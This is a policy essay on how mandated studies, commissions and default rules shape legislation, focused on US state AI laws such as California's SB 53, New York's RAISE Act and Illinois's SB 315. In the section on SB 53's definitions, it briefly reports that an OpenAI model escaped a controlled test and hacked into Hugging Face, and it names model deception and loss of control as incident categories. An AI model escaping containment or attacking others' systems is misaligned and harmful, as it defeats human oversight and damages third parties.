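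Opponents still warned of rationing, and doctors and drug companies lobbied against the board. Spending grew slowly enough that the actuary never triggered the process, and no president appointed any of the board's 15 members. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and Congress did so in an ordinary budget law in February 2018. The special repeal procedure did not prevent this, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from passing a new statute.

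Base closure and the Medicare board used similar rules but faced very different opposition. A closure list hurt a few dozen districts and left members from the rest relieved, whereas cuts to Medicare payments would have affected doctors and patients in all 435. The base closure commissions also finished each round within months, before opponents could organize a repeal, while the Medicare board was permanent and its opponents had eight years to organize one. A legislature that wants a default rule to last should probably limit how many districts lose and finish the process quickly.

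### Delegation and accountability

The main objection to default rules is that legislators should make the law and answer to voters for it. A member whose local base was on the closure list could vote against the list, knowing it would survive, and blame the commissioners, who never faced an election. People who thought the process had gone wrong also had little recourse in court. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closure of the Philadelphia shipyard, the Supreme Court held that the challengers' grounds did not allow courts to review the president's decision to approve a list.

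Defenders can reply that Congress voted openly for the procedure, set the criteria in advance and kept the power to reject the result. Voters could also hold members responsible for creating the commission. This answer is more convincing for a single list drawn up under published criteria than for a permanent board with wide powers.

The force of a recommendation that takes effect unless rejected also depends on whether legislators can actually reject it. Leaders who can keep a bill off the agenda can usually keep a resolution of rejection off it too, so a proposal that most members oppose could become law. The base closure act dealt with this by letting members bring the resolution to the floor if a committee did not act on it. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a federal rejection also has to pass both houses and go to the president, who may favor the proposal. Some states have similar requirements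 for rejecting a regulation.

Drafted bills raise a milder version of the same worry. Legislators still vote, but they may defer to experts on wording they have not studied closely. California courts treat the law commission's official comments as evidence of what the Legislature meant, and appellate courts have cited its materials in more than a thousand published opinions. Unelected commissioners therefore influence how judges read a statute long after it passes. The commission objects when courts rely on preliminary drafts that legislators never saw.

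### Changing a number in a law

Both devices are well suited to numerical thresholds that decide which companies a law covers. The frontier AI transparency laws, for example, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and impose some duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such numbers can go out of date quickly. If new methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a quarter of the computation, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^25 and fall outside the law.

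An agency told to review the number each year could attach a one-line amendment to its report. The main benefit is that legislators would receive a specific proposal, with reasons, and would not have to agree on a figure themselves. It would save very little drafting, since the amendment only replaces one number with another. As with the law commissions, somebody would still have to introduce the amendment, and legislators could add unrelated changes to it.

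Under a default rule, the agency's number would take effect after, say, 90 days unless the legislature rejected it. The statute could limit each change to a fixed range and list the evidence the agency must consider, which would partly answer the objection about delegation. Legislators may still refuse to give up the decision. California dropped a plan to let its Attorney General update a definition in SB 53.

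Companies near a threshold also have a stake in where it is set. Raising it would exempt a few companies, which have good reason to lobby the agency, and the public would barely notice. In base closure the people with the most at stake opposed the recommendation, but here they might support it, and few legislators would bother to organize a rejection. A legislature could guard against this by letting changes that bring more companies under the law take effect by default, and requiring an ordinary vote for changes that exempt them.

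## Whether mandated studies of AI have led to AI laws

Most of the AI laws that US states passed in 2022 did little more than order further study. BSA, a trade group for software companies, tracked 125 state bills on AI and automated decisions that year. States enacted six of them, mainly to create commissions and task forces in Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont.

Vermont, Texas and California have each ordered and received a study of AI. None of these studies came with a rule that would take effect if the legislature did nothing, so any recommendation needed a sponsor and a majority to become law.

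| Study | Year ordered | Due | Delivered or released | Laws that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont task force | 2018 | 15 January 2020 | January 2020 | Act on state government's use of AI, May 2022 |
| Texas advisory council | 2023 | 1 December 2024 | December 2024 | Two AI acts, 2025 |
| California inventory, first report | 2023 | 1 January 2025 | January 2025 | No law traced to it |
| California inventory, second report | 2023 | 1 January 2026 | June 2026 | No law traced to it |

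Three mandates are too few to estimate how often such studies lead to laws. Even if they were a random sample and two had clearly led to laws, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. They are not a random sample, because a study that leads to a law leaves more documents than an unread one and is easier to find. A proper count would also have to include the AI studies ordered by Colorado, Washington State and Congress. But three cases are enough to check whether a law can be traced to a report and what else helped it pass.

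### Vermont

Representative Brian Cina first proposed a Vermont commission on AI policy in 2017. In 2018, legislators took up a narrower bill that created a task force to study the subject for a year, according to VTDigger (2018). Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a member of the House Energy and Technology Committee, said that "we need to know whether we need to be regulating".

According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the legislature in 2019 gave the task force until 15 January 2020 to finish and named two committees to receive its report. One was Energy and Technology, which had considered the original bill. The task force finished in January 2020 and argued that states had a role in regulating AI, especially where national governments were not acting.

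The recommendations had mixed success. A bill on the economic incentives the task force had proposed moved from the Energy and Technology committee to the commerce committee in February 2020, and LegiScan's *VT H0920* (2020) lists it as dead. The pandemic interrupted the session a few weeks after the move, so the change of committee may have contributed little to the bill's failure.

The Energy and Technology committee kept working on the recommendations about the state's own use of AI. Yantachka (2022), a committee member, wrote in *Legislative Report 1/22/2022* that it had spent part of the summer on H.410, a bill to carry out some of them. Cina, the bill's lead sponsor, said that it addressed many of the task force's recommendations and had passed the House unanimously after a year of testimony. His comments appear in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement from VPIRG, a consumer group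 that supported the bill. According to the Vermont Legislature's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022), the witnesses included a former member of the task force, and the governor approved the bill on 24 May 2022, 28 months after the task force's report.

It is hard to say how much the report contributed to this law. Cina had wanted a commission three years before the task force finished, and would probably have proposed one again without the report. But his colleagues would support only a short study in 2018, and in 2022 the House voted unanimously for a permanent system of oversight. The report probably helped to change their minds, although AI had become much more familiar in those four years. The bill also applied only to state government, so technology companies had little reason to fight it.

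The study led to a Vermont law, much of which set up bodies to do further study. The law mainly created a new division of state government for AI and an advisory council. The council will expire on 30 June 2030 under the current text on the Vermont Legislature's website.

### Texas

A 2023 Texas act created the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council and made its report due on 1 December 2024, shortly before the next session of the legislature, which meets in odd-numbered years. The legislature told the council to review lists of the automated systems that agencies used, assess how these systems affected residents' rights, and recommend what agencies could do without a new law. The council delivered its report in December 2024 and disbanded, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

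The council's leaders could also introduce bills themselves. GovTech's *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* named Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker as co-chairs, and each carried an AI bill that passed in 2025. Virginia's audit commission is similar, in that its members oversee studies and then introduce the resulting bills.

Parker's bill, SB 1964, has the closer connection to the council's work. It requires government agencies to follow a code of ethics for AI and minimum standards based on a federal framework for managing risk, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1964* (2025). The legislature had asked the council to consider ethical guidelines for the same agencies. The shared subject doesn't prove that Parker took the provisions from the council's report, but he had helped run the council.

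Capriglione's bill, HB 149, is the better-known law because it also applies to private companies. For example, it prohibits AI systems designed to incite self-harm or crime, and it lets companies test systems in a "sandbox" where some state rules don't apply. The Texas Tribune traces the sandbox to a recommendation by a select committee of House members, which no statute had required to report. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 149* also opens by citing that committee. The Tribune reports that the advisory council's findings "informed" the year's legislation, but doesn't link them to a particular provision of HB 149.

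The Texas case also shows the limits of both studies, which can't explain why one of Capriglione's bills passed and the other failed. His first attempt to regulate private companies, HB 1709, covered AI in health care, employment and finance and was modeled on the European Union's AI Act. The technology industry called it too broad and burdensome, and it never reached a House committee. He then introduced HB 149, which was much narrower and passed. The sponsor, the session and the available studies were the same for both bills, so the industry's opposition to the first bill is a more likely reason for the different outcomes.

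HB 149 also created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council to make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. The provision took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after the old council disbanded.

### California's inventory of automated systems

A list of the automated systems that agencies use is a good starting point for legislators who want to regulate them, but it can be difficult to get. In New York City, a task force on such systems finished its report in 2019, and council member Peter Koo proposed requiring agencies to annually disclose every system they used. At a committee hearing in January 2020, the task force's co-chairs acknowledged criticism that their recommendations had not gone far enough. The committee then postponed Koo's bill until the next session (Inside Global Tech, 2020). The city adopted a yearly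 reporting law in 2022.

California's Assembly Bill 302, which the governor signed in October 2023, required a similar list for state government. The Department of Technology had to make a "comprehensive inventory" of high-risk automated decision systems and report on it to legislative committees every year, starting on 1 January 2025. A system is high-risk if an agency uses it to assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, health care or treatment by the criminal courts. *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), written by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, predicted that the inventory would show which systems influenced unemployment insurance and time in prison.

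The first report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), arrived in January 2025. The department had asked 204 agencies to report their systems and emailed them weekly reminders. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system, according to the report, which instead gave several pages of general advice on the benefits and risks of such systems.

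This was hard to believe because, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the corrections department scored most prisoners' risk of reoffending, partly with a commercial program called COMPAS. The employment department had also used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters when it paused 1.1 million people's unemployment benefits at the end of 2020. About 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves and that "I only know what they report back up to us".

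Legislative staff had meanwhile estimated that a bill to make agencies assess the risks of similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. An anonymous source told CalMatters that both claims could not be true. Porat suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. A less charitable explanation, which nobody has shown to be true, is that agencies gave both answers because it suited them. Any agency that reported a system had to describe the data it used and its precautions against discrimination, and a high cost estimate made the bill less likely to pass.

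The department's records suggest that it did little checking. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the data behind the first report and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency's name, as they described in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026). They also noted that AB 302 has no procedure for verifying agencies' claims and no penalty for inaccurate ones.

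### The second inventory

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters fraud detector, plus one in development and one that its agency had dropped. Another listed system is a corrections department program that scores people from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending. People who score 5 can't join the state's community reentry programs and get stricter supervision on parole.

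Some of the systems had been in use for years, and COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The first report was therefore wrong, at least about these systems. It had come out roughly on time and 97 percent of agencies had replied, so it did well on the measures a legislature can easily check.

The department said that it found more systems the second time because it had evaluated the responses more thoroughly and met with agencies. That can only be part of the explanation, because it held these meetings with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Ten agencies reported one at some point in the second survey, compared with none in the first, and six of the ten later decided that their systems didn't meet the definition. The meetings could remove a system from the list, or perhaps uncover another at the same agency, but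 they couldn't uncover one at an agency that had answered "no". Press coverage of the first report may have done more to change agencies' answers.

Copeland and Glaberson thought two systems were still missing. One assesses how much home care disabled people receive, and the other predicts which members of Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes, are at risk. They called AB 302 a failed experiment and argued that inventories like the one it requires make automated systems seem a normal part of government. The second inventory is some evidence against their view, because it corrected much of what journalists had criticized in the first. Journalists could criticize the first only because the department had to give it to the legislature. The department refused, on security grounds, to give CalMatters a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI that the governor had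 ordered in late 2023.

The department published its better inventory too late for at least one bill. SB 1248, which would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system to make a decision, died in the appropriations process in May 2026. The department's report was due on 1 January but came out on 12 June. Until then, the only official inventory legislators had seen listed no high-risk systems. The bill might well have died anyway, since its opponents may have objected to the cost.

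The same department must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027. Unlike the inventory, this job requires the department to assess technical evidence itself and consult outsiders. However, it could easily repeat its mistake if it learned about powerful models mainly from developers that already accept that the law covers them. The department most needs to hear about any company that has found a way to build an equally capable model with less computation, but such a company would be in the same position as an agency that answered "no".

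### SB 53 and the governor's report

No mandated report prompted the frontier AI transparency laws. California's law began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and announced that he would work with outside experts on a different approach. Those experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

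Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group had published anything. At first the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing project. He added the transparency duties in July, a few weeks after the group's final report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

This order of events suggests that the report changed the bill's contents, although Wiener had already decided to try again. In the law's findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators credit the group with "sound principles" and cite its report, along with testimony from legislative hearings, as reflecting advances that could bring catastrophic risk. Such findings are weak evidence of the report's influence by themselves, because they also serve a political purpose by making it awkward for a governor to veto a bill that praises his own experts.

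SB 1047 had passed both chambers and failed only because Newsom vetoed it. The report from his working group gave Wiener a good idea of what Newsom would accept. This was a large advantage over a report from an agency to the legislature, which can't offer such guidance unless the agency knows the governor's views.

The bill also required less of the industry than SB 1047 would have. According to the findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. Much of SB 53 made this practice a legal requirement. Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover, endorsed the bill before it passed. The 16 findings mention no actual accident and describe hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possibilities.

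### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's RAISE Act had two determined sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they said that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Sponsors have a reason to emphasize their opponents' strength, but the opposition was real. The sponsors also cited the International AI Safety Report, overseen by a panel of advisers from 30 countries. They were using other people's research to support a bill they already had, much as Weiss found congressional staff doing in the 1980s.

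The final text draws more on California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York kept a few stricter rules, such as requiring incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

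The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026. The bill's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition was a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers.

By borrowing from the text of California's law, legislators in other states could use definitions that California's legislature had already debated, and companies could follow similar rules in each state. A nervous governor could also take some reassurance from the fact that the country's largest AI industry already had to comply. A bill drafted by a law commission also provides these benefits.

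If the California working group shaped SB 53, its report indirectly influenced laws in three states. Someone who looked only for bills in the legislature that received a report would miss this influence. But New York's bill existed before SB 53 became law, so the working group could have influenced only part of the New York bill's final form.

In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which began as a proposal for private organizations to certify AI systems, and AB 1405, which began as a plan for AI auditors to register with the state. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the state enacted them more than three months before the first SB 53 reports were due, so those reports can't have prompted either act.

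### Sponsors, opponents and borrowed texts

Capriglione and Wiener each sponsored an ambitious AI bill that failed and a narrower one that became law. Each was just as committed the first time, so a committed sponsor was not enough. Nor were the studies, which Capriglione already had when his first bill failed. For the second bill, each gave up some of what opponents disliked most. In New York, the governor made the sponsors do the same after their bill had passed the legislature.

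A sponsor may still be necessary. Cina, Capriglione, Parker and Wiener were all working on AI policy before the relevant study was finished, and Gounardes and Bores had no mandated study. This is a serious problem for a yearly agency report, which can continue after its sponsor leaves office. Vermont's law came more than two years after the report, but Cina was still in office to carry the bill.

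Incidents had a limited effect in these cases. They can make legislators want to act without making clear what a law should require. In the clearest example of harm, California wrongly paused unemployment benefits in 2020. This may have helped AB 302 pass, since the staff analysis mentioned unemployment insurance, but the law only ordered a list, and the employment department then left its fraud detector off it.

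The mandated studies seem to have been most useful where legislators agreed on the aim but lacked details, as with rules for government's own use of AI in Vermont and probably in Texas. Neither case shows that a report can lead a legislator to sponsor a bill they would not otherwise have sponsored. Better evidence would be a legislator who had shown no interest in AI, read a mandated report, and then introduced a bill that nobody had proposed before.

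## What the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require

The frontier AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois each require a state agency to report to the legislature every year. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first reports are due on 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

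Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws require large frontier developers to send the state incident reports and regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. These filings are exempt from public records requests, so legislators will learn about them mainly from what the agencies decide to pass on.

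### The clauses side by side

The table compares the yearly reports, using AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, definitions | California, incidents and whistleblowers | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Department of Technology | Office of Emergency Services (incidents); Attorney General (whistleblowers) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
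| First due | By 1 January 2027 | "Beginning" 1 January 2027 | "Beginning" 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Recipients | Legislature | Legislature and governor | Governor, party leaders in both houses, senior members of two committees | General Assembly and governor |
| Subjects | Three definitions | Anonymized totals | Anonymized incident data, safety information, relevant developments, changes to the law | Same as New York |
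| Duty to recommend | Yes, on whether and how to update the definitions | None | Updates "if any" | Updates "if any" |
| Named committee | None | None | One in each house | None |
| Hearing | None | None | None | None |
| Required response | None | None | None | None |
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None |
| Penalty for a late report | None | None | None | None |
| Power to change rules without a new law | None | Can accept equivalent federal incident rules | Can make rules, including new reporting requirements | Can accept equivalent federal rules |

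The laws penalize developers, but not agencies, for being late. In California, a large frontier developer that fails to send a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million. In New York, one that fails to file its disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Illinois charges the same amount.

Some of the due dates are also vague. California's Department of Technology must report on or before 1 January, but the state's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General need only produce a yearly report "beginning" on that date. Either could argue that a report sent in December 2027 was on time. New York's clause has the same weakness. GAO blamed vague dates for some of the late reports to Congress in the 1970s.

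Illinois legislators will wait the longest for their first report, but it could be the best informed. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the audit. By the time the agency writes its first report, it should have two years of incident reports and perhaps a first round of audits. The agency can also charge developers for the cost of administering the law, which California's SB 53 doesn't allow for, so it has less reason to blame a late report on a lack of staff.

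An agency in New York or Illinois can comply without recommending anything, because it only has to include updates "if any." California's Department of Technology can recommend keeping the definitions as they are, but it has to take a position on them each year, which gives legislators who disagree a conclusion to challenge.

### Three definitions

The department must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." SB 53 lists five things for it to take into account:

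- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the answer

These considerations mostly favor keeping a numerical threshold based on computation, which a company can estimate before training. A test based on measured abilities would track the danger more closely, but it would be much harder to apply in advance because a company can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. Outsiders would have trouble checking either measure, since companies often keep their computing figures private. The most likely recommendations are therefore a different number or no change.

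The clause also leaves out a problem that legislators foresaw. They warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. But the department's task is to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier. It could report that other models had become dangerous, but a recommendation to cover them would be hard to square with its instructions.

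The department also does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which became the more urgent question in 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That summer, one of OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A hack that injures nobody could still qualify on other grounds, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. State officials seem to have doubted that the wording was broad enough. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reported that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on recommendations that included updating the definition to cover such attacks.

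The New York and Illinois agencies could address that question in their yearly reports because they can recommend changes to any part of their laws. California's clause works better for getting an answer to a question that legislators already had in 2025.

The California Department of Technology had also stopped accepting public comments by then. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it would review only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. It can still use later evidence that it finds itself, and the law requires it to assess recent developments. The department reserved the right to publish the comments with the senders' names, which would let outsiders see whether anyone besides the largest developers and their critics had commented.

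### The power that legislators removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change a definition directly. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describe a power to update the definition of "foundation model," the broader category that includes frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) instead describes a power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced this power with the department's yearly report in September 2025.

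The committee's staff listed this among the changes made to satisfy opponents. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. California's legislators withheld the power to act and kept only the duty to report, unlike the War Powers Resolution, which paired the two.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the Legislature must adopt any update to the law. California lawmakers have not enacted most of the State Auditor's recommendations to them, although changing one number is simpler than most of what an auditor proposes. A National Law Review commentary therefore seems too confident when it concludes from the yearly review that the law's scope "will likely evolve over time."

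The state's public list of required reports gives "Legislature" as the only recipient of the definitions report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* has due dates for every year to 2039. Its end date is "N/A," although the state usually limits new reporting duties to four years, so the department's duty is not set to lapse. As of August 2026, the department had not filed a report.

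### What the other California reports will contain

The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must send "anonymized and aggregated" information but need not recommend anything. So few companies develop frontier models that the information may not tell legislators much. If two companies reported three incidents in a year, the office could give the total and perhaps sort the incidents by type, but a description detailed enough to suggest a remedy would probably identify the company. If the total is zero, legislators won't know whether the year was safe or the incidents fell outside the definition.

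The Attorney General's report will have a similar problem. It covers whistleblower reports from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a small group even at a large company. Protecting their identities is a good reason to leave out details, but legislators can base very little of a bill on a count of reports.

Both offices may also forward individual incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, after considering trade secrets and security. One detailed report could be more useful to a committee than a yearly total, but the offices decide whether to send it, and SB 53 doesn't specify when they should.

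The larger gap concerns models companies use internally. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments of these models, usually every three months. But the yearly report covers only critical safety incidents, and the provision on forwarding documents to the Legislature doesn't mention the summaries. Legislators could therefore receive every report SB 53 requires without learning how companies rate the danger of using AI to build more powerful AI. New York's office may forward such summaries to other government bodies, and both it and the Illinois agency can include in their yearly reports any information they consider relevant to frontier model safety.

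SB 53 also provides for a one-time report, due by 1 January 2027, on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Fourteen people from universities, unions, public interest groups and the technology field would design the cluster, estimate its cost, recommend how to pay for it, and then disband. These provisions take effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for them.

The Legislature probably hasn't paid for the CalCompute cluster. In November 2026, experts advising Newsom proposed funding it through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But even a small appropriation for planning alone would have triggered the duty to report. If the Legislature appropriated nothing, no report is due in January.

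### New York's named readers and its rulemaking power

New York's office must send its report to nine people: the governor, the majority and minority leaders of each house, and the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate's internet and technology committee and the Assembly's science and technology committee. Naming recipients is a clear improvement on addressing the report to the "Legislature," and members of both parties will have the report if the majority changes. But none of the nine has to read it, reply to a recommendation or hold a hearing.

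The office's power to make rules probably matters more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the legislature created the office within the Department of Financial Services in the March 2026 amendments. Under *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026), the office can adopt rules to implement the law and "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements, such as reporting what happened after an incident or sending safety frameworks to the office.

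The New York office that writes the report can carry out some of its own recommendations. For example, if it found developers' incident reports too short to be useful, it could issue a rule requiring more detail, whereas its counterpart in California might have to ask the Legislature for a new law.

The office probably can't use this power to change who counts as a large frontier developer, because the legislature wrote the computing and revenue thresholds into the statute. A court could also strike down a rule that goes beyond reporting and transparency, as one did with the New York pay committee's limits on outside income. The words "may consider" add a little more doubt, because permission to consider a requirement does not clearly include permission to impose it, although the general power to make rules comes first in the section.

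If the office fixes problems by rule, it will have fewer changes to recommend to the legislature. The share of its recommendations that become law would then be a poor measure of its influence, because it would leave out improvements made without a bill.

### How long an amendment would take

If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, an ordinary bill could not put it into effect before 1 January 2028. Under the state constitution, most new statutes take effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment. SB 53 is a useful model for the steps between the recommendation and the new law. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives the dates for SB 53, except the day it took effect, which comes from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*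 (2026). The dates for the new bill assume that the Legislature keeps its usual calendar.

| Step | SB 53 | Bill based on the first definitions report |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 January 2025 | By late February 2027 |
| Passage by the first house | 28 May 2025 | By early June 2027 |
| Passage by the second house | 12 September 2025 | By mid-September 2027 |
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 | By mid-October 2027 |
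| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 |

The department's second report would be due on the day the first amendment took effect, so its staff would have to write it before seeing how the new definition worked. By then the public comments that informed the amendment would be at least 19 months old.

The Assembly committee's staff cited a projection that gives some idea of how much can change in that time. They expected the largest models of 2026 to use about 100 times as much computation as those of 2023, and those of 2030 to use 10,000 times as much. That is another hundredfold increase in the four years after 2026. At a steady rate, the increase over 19 of those 48 months would be

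$$100^{19/48} \approx 6.2$$

If only the very largest models exceeded a threshold when the comments closed, then by the time it took effect it would thus cover models trained with about a sixth as much computation as the largest ones. The law would apply to more companies than the department intended. More efficient training methods would make it apply to too few.

After the February deadline for new bills, a legislator can still act on a recommendation by amending an existing bill, as Senator Scott Wiener did when he added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025. A report that arrived in April 2027 could therefore lead to a law that year. If nobody used it in 2027, a bill introduced in January 2028 would take effect at the start of 2029.

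Legislators can also pass an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Such a majority is possible on this subject, since the Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. But it would be an unusual amount of effort for an update to a definition, unless members thought a dangerous model was about to fall outside the law.

### A faster report from the governor

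By December 2026, the most influential report on SB 53 was one that no statute had required. Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave experts two months to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it on 18 November. By contrast, SB 53 gave the Department of Technology 15 months from the governor's signature to review three definitions.

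According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the proposals would also have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit how far companies let AI systems design their own successors. CalMatters adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

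Within a week, Newsom said that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. That schedule is very optimistic, because legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December, and the state constitution normally bars a house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. Three quarters of the members can waive this rule. Otherwise the first hearing would fall on 7 January, after Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has taken over. Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

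The governor wanted the November report, incidents had made its subject urgent, and even OpenAI had called in August for amendments to SB 53. A reporting clause cannot create those conditions. A mandated report is more valuable in a quiet year, when nobody in power would think to order one. The Legislature has not yet voted on any of the November proposals, which have reached only the drafting stage.

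It could still help the definitions report. The Department of Technology belongs to the Government Operations Agency, so the two reports come from the same part of the government. If a bill to amend SB 53 is already before the Legislature in January, a member could add a new threshold to it without finding a sponsor for a separate bill. That would be useful because Wiener has won a seat in Congress and is leaving the state Senate just as the first reports his law requires arrive. But legislators busy with shutdown orders and independent testing may ignore a technical report on three definitions.

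### If Congress overrides the states

Federal law could make some of the reports pointless, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. No federal statute preempts it yet. Over the past year, the attempts to override state AI laws came mainly from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

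The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would instead let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. Any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced.

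The bill's earlier wording could have made it hard for California to act on its definitions report. A lower threshold would bring new companies under SB 53, and under that wording they could have argued that the state had no power to impose a new obligation on them. Under the November outline, a change that made the law stricter would probably survive. At a panel in December, a Utah state representative criticized a three-year preemption provision in a federal proposal, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). During a three-year preemption, the department would have to send at least two reports whose main recommendations the Legislature might be unable to enact.

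A federal law could also influence the department's recommendations, because SB 53 requires the department to align them with a federal definition where this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, so its passage would be a strong reason to keep California's threshold, even if the evidence favored a change.

All three laws let developers comply with incident reporting requirements by following equivalent federal rules, once the state agency has approved them. New York still requires these developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report, but California and Illinois do not. If a federal reporting system began and every developer chose it, New York's yearly report could continue as before, while the other two states might have no new incidents to summarize.

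### The European alternative

In the European Union, the body that writes the reports can also propose laws. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review parts of the act on a fixed schedule. For example, it must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It reports to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and must propose amendments to the act where necessary.

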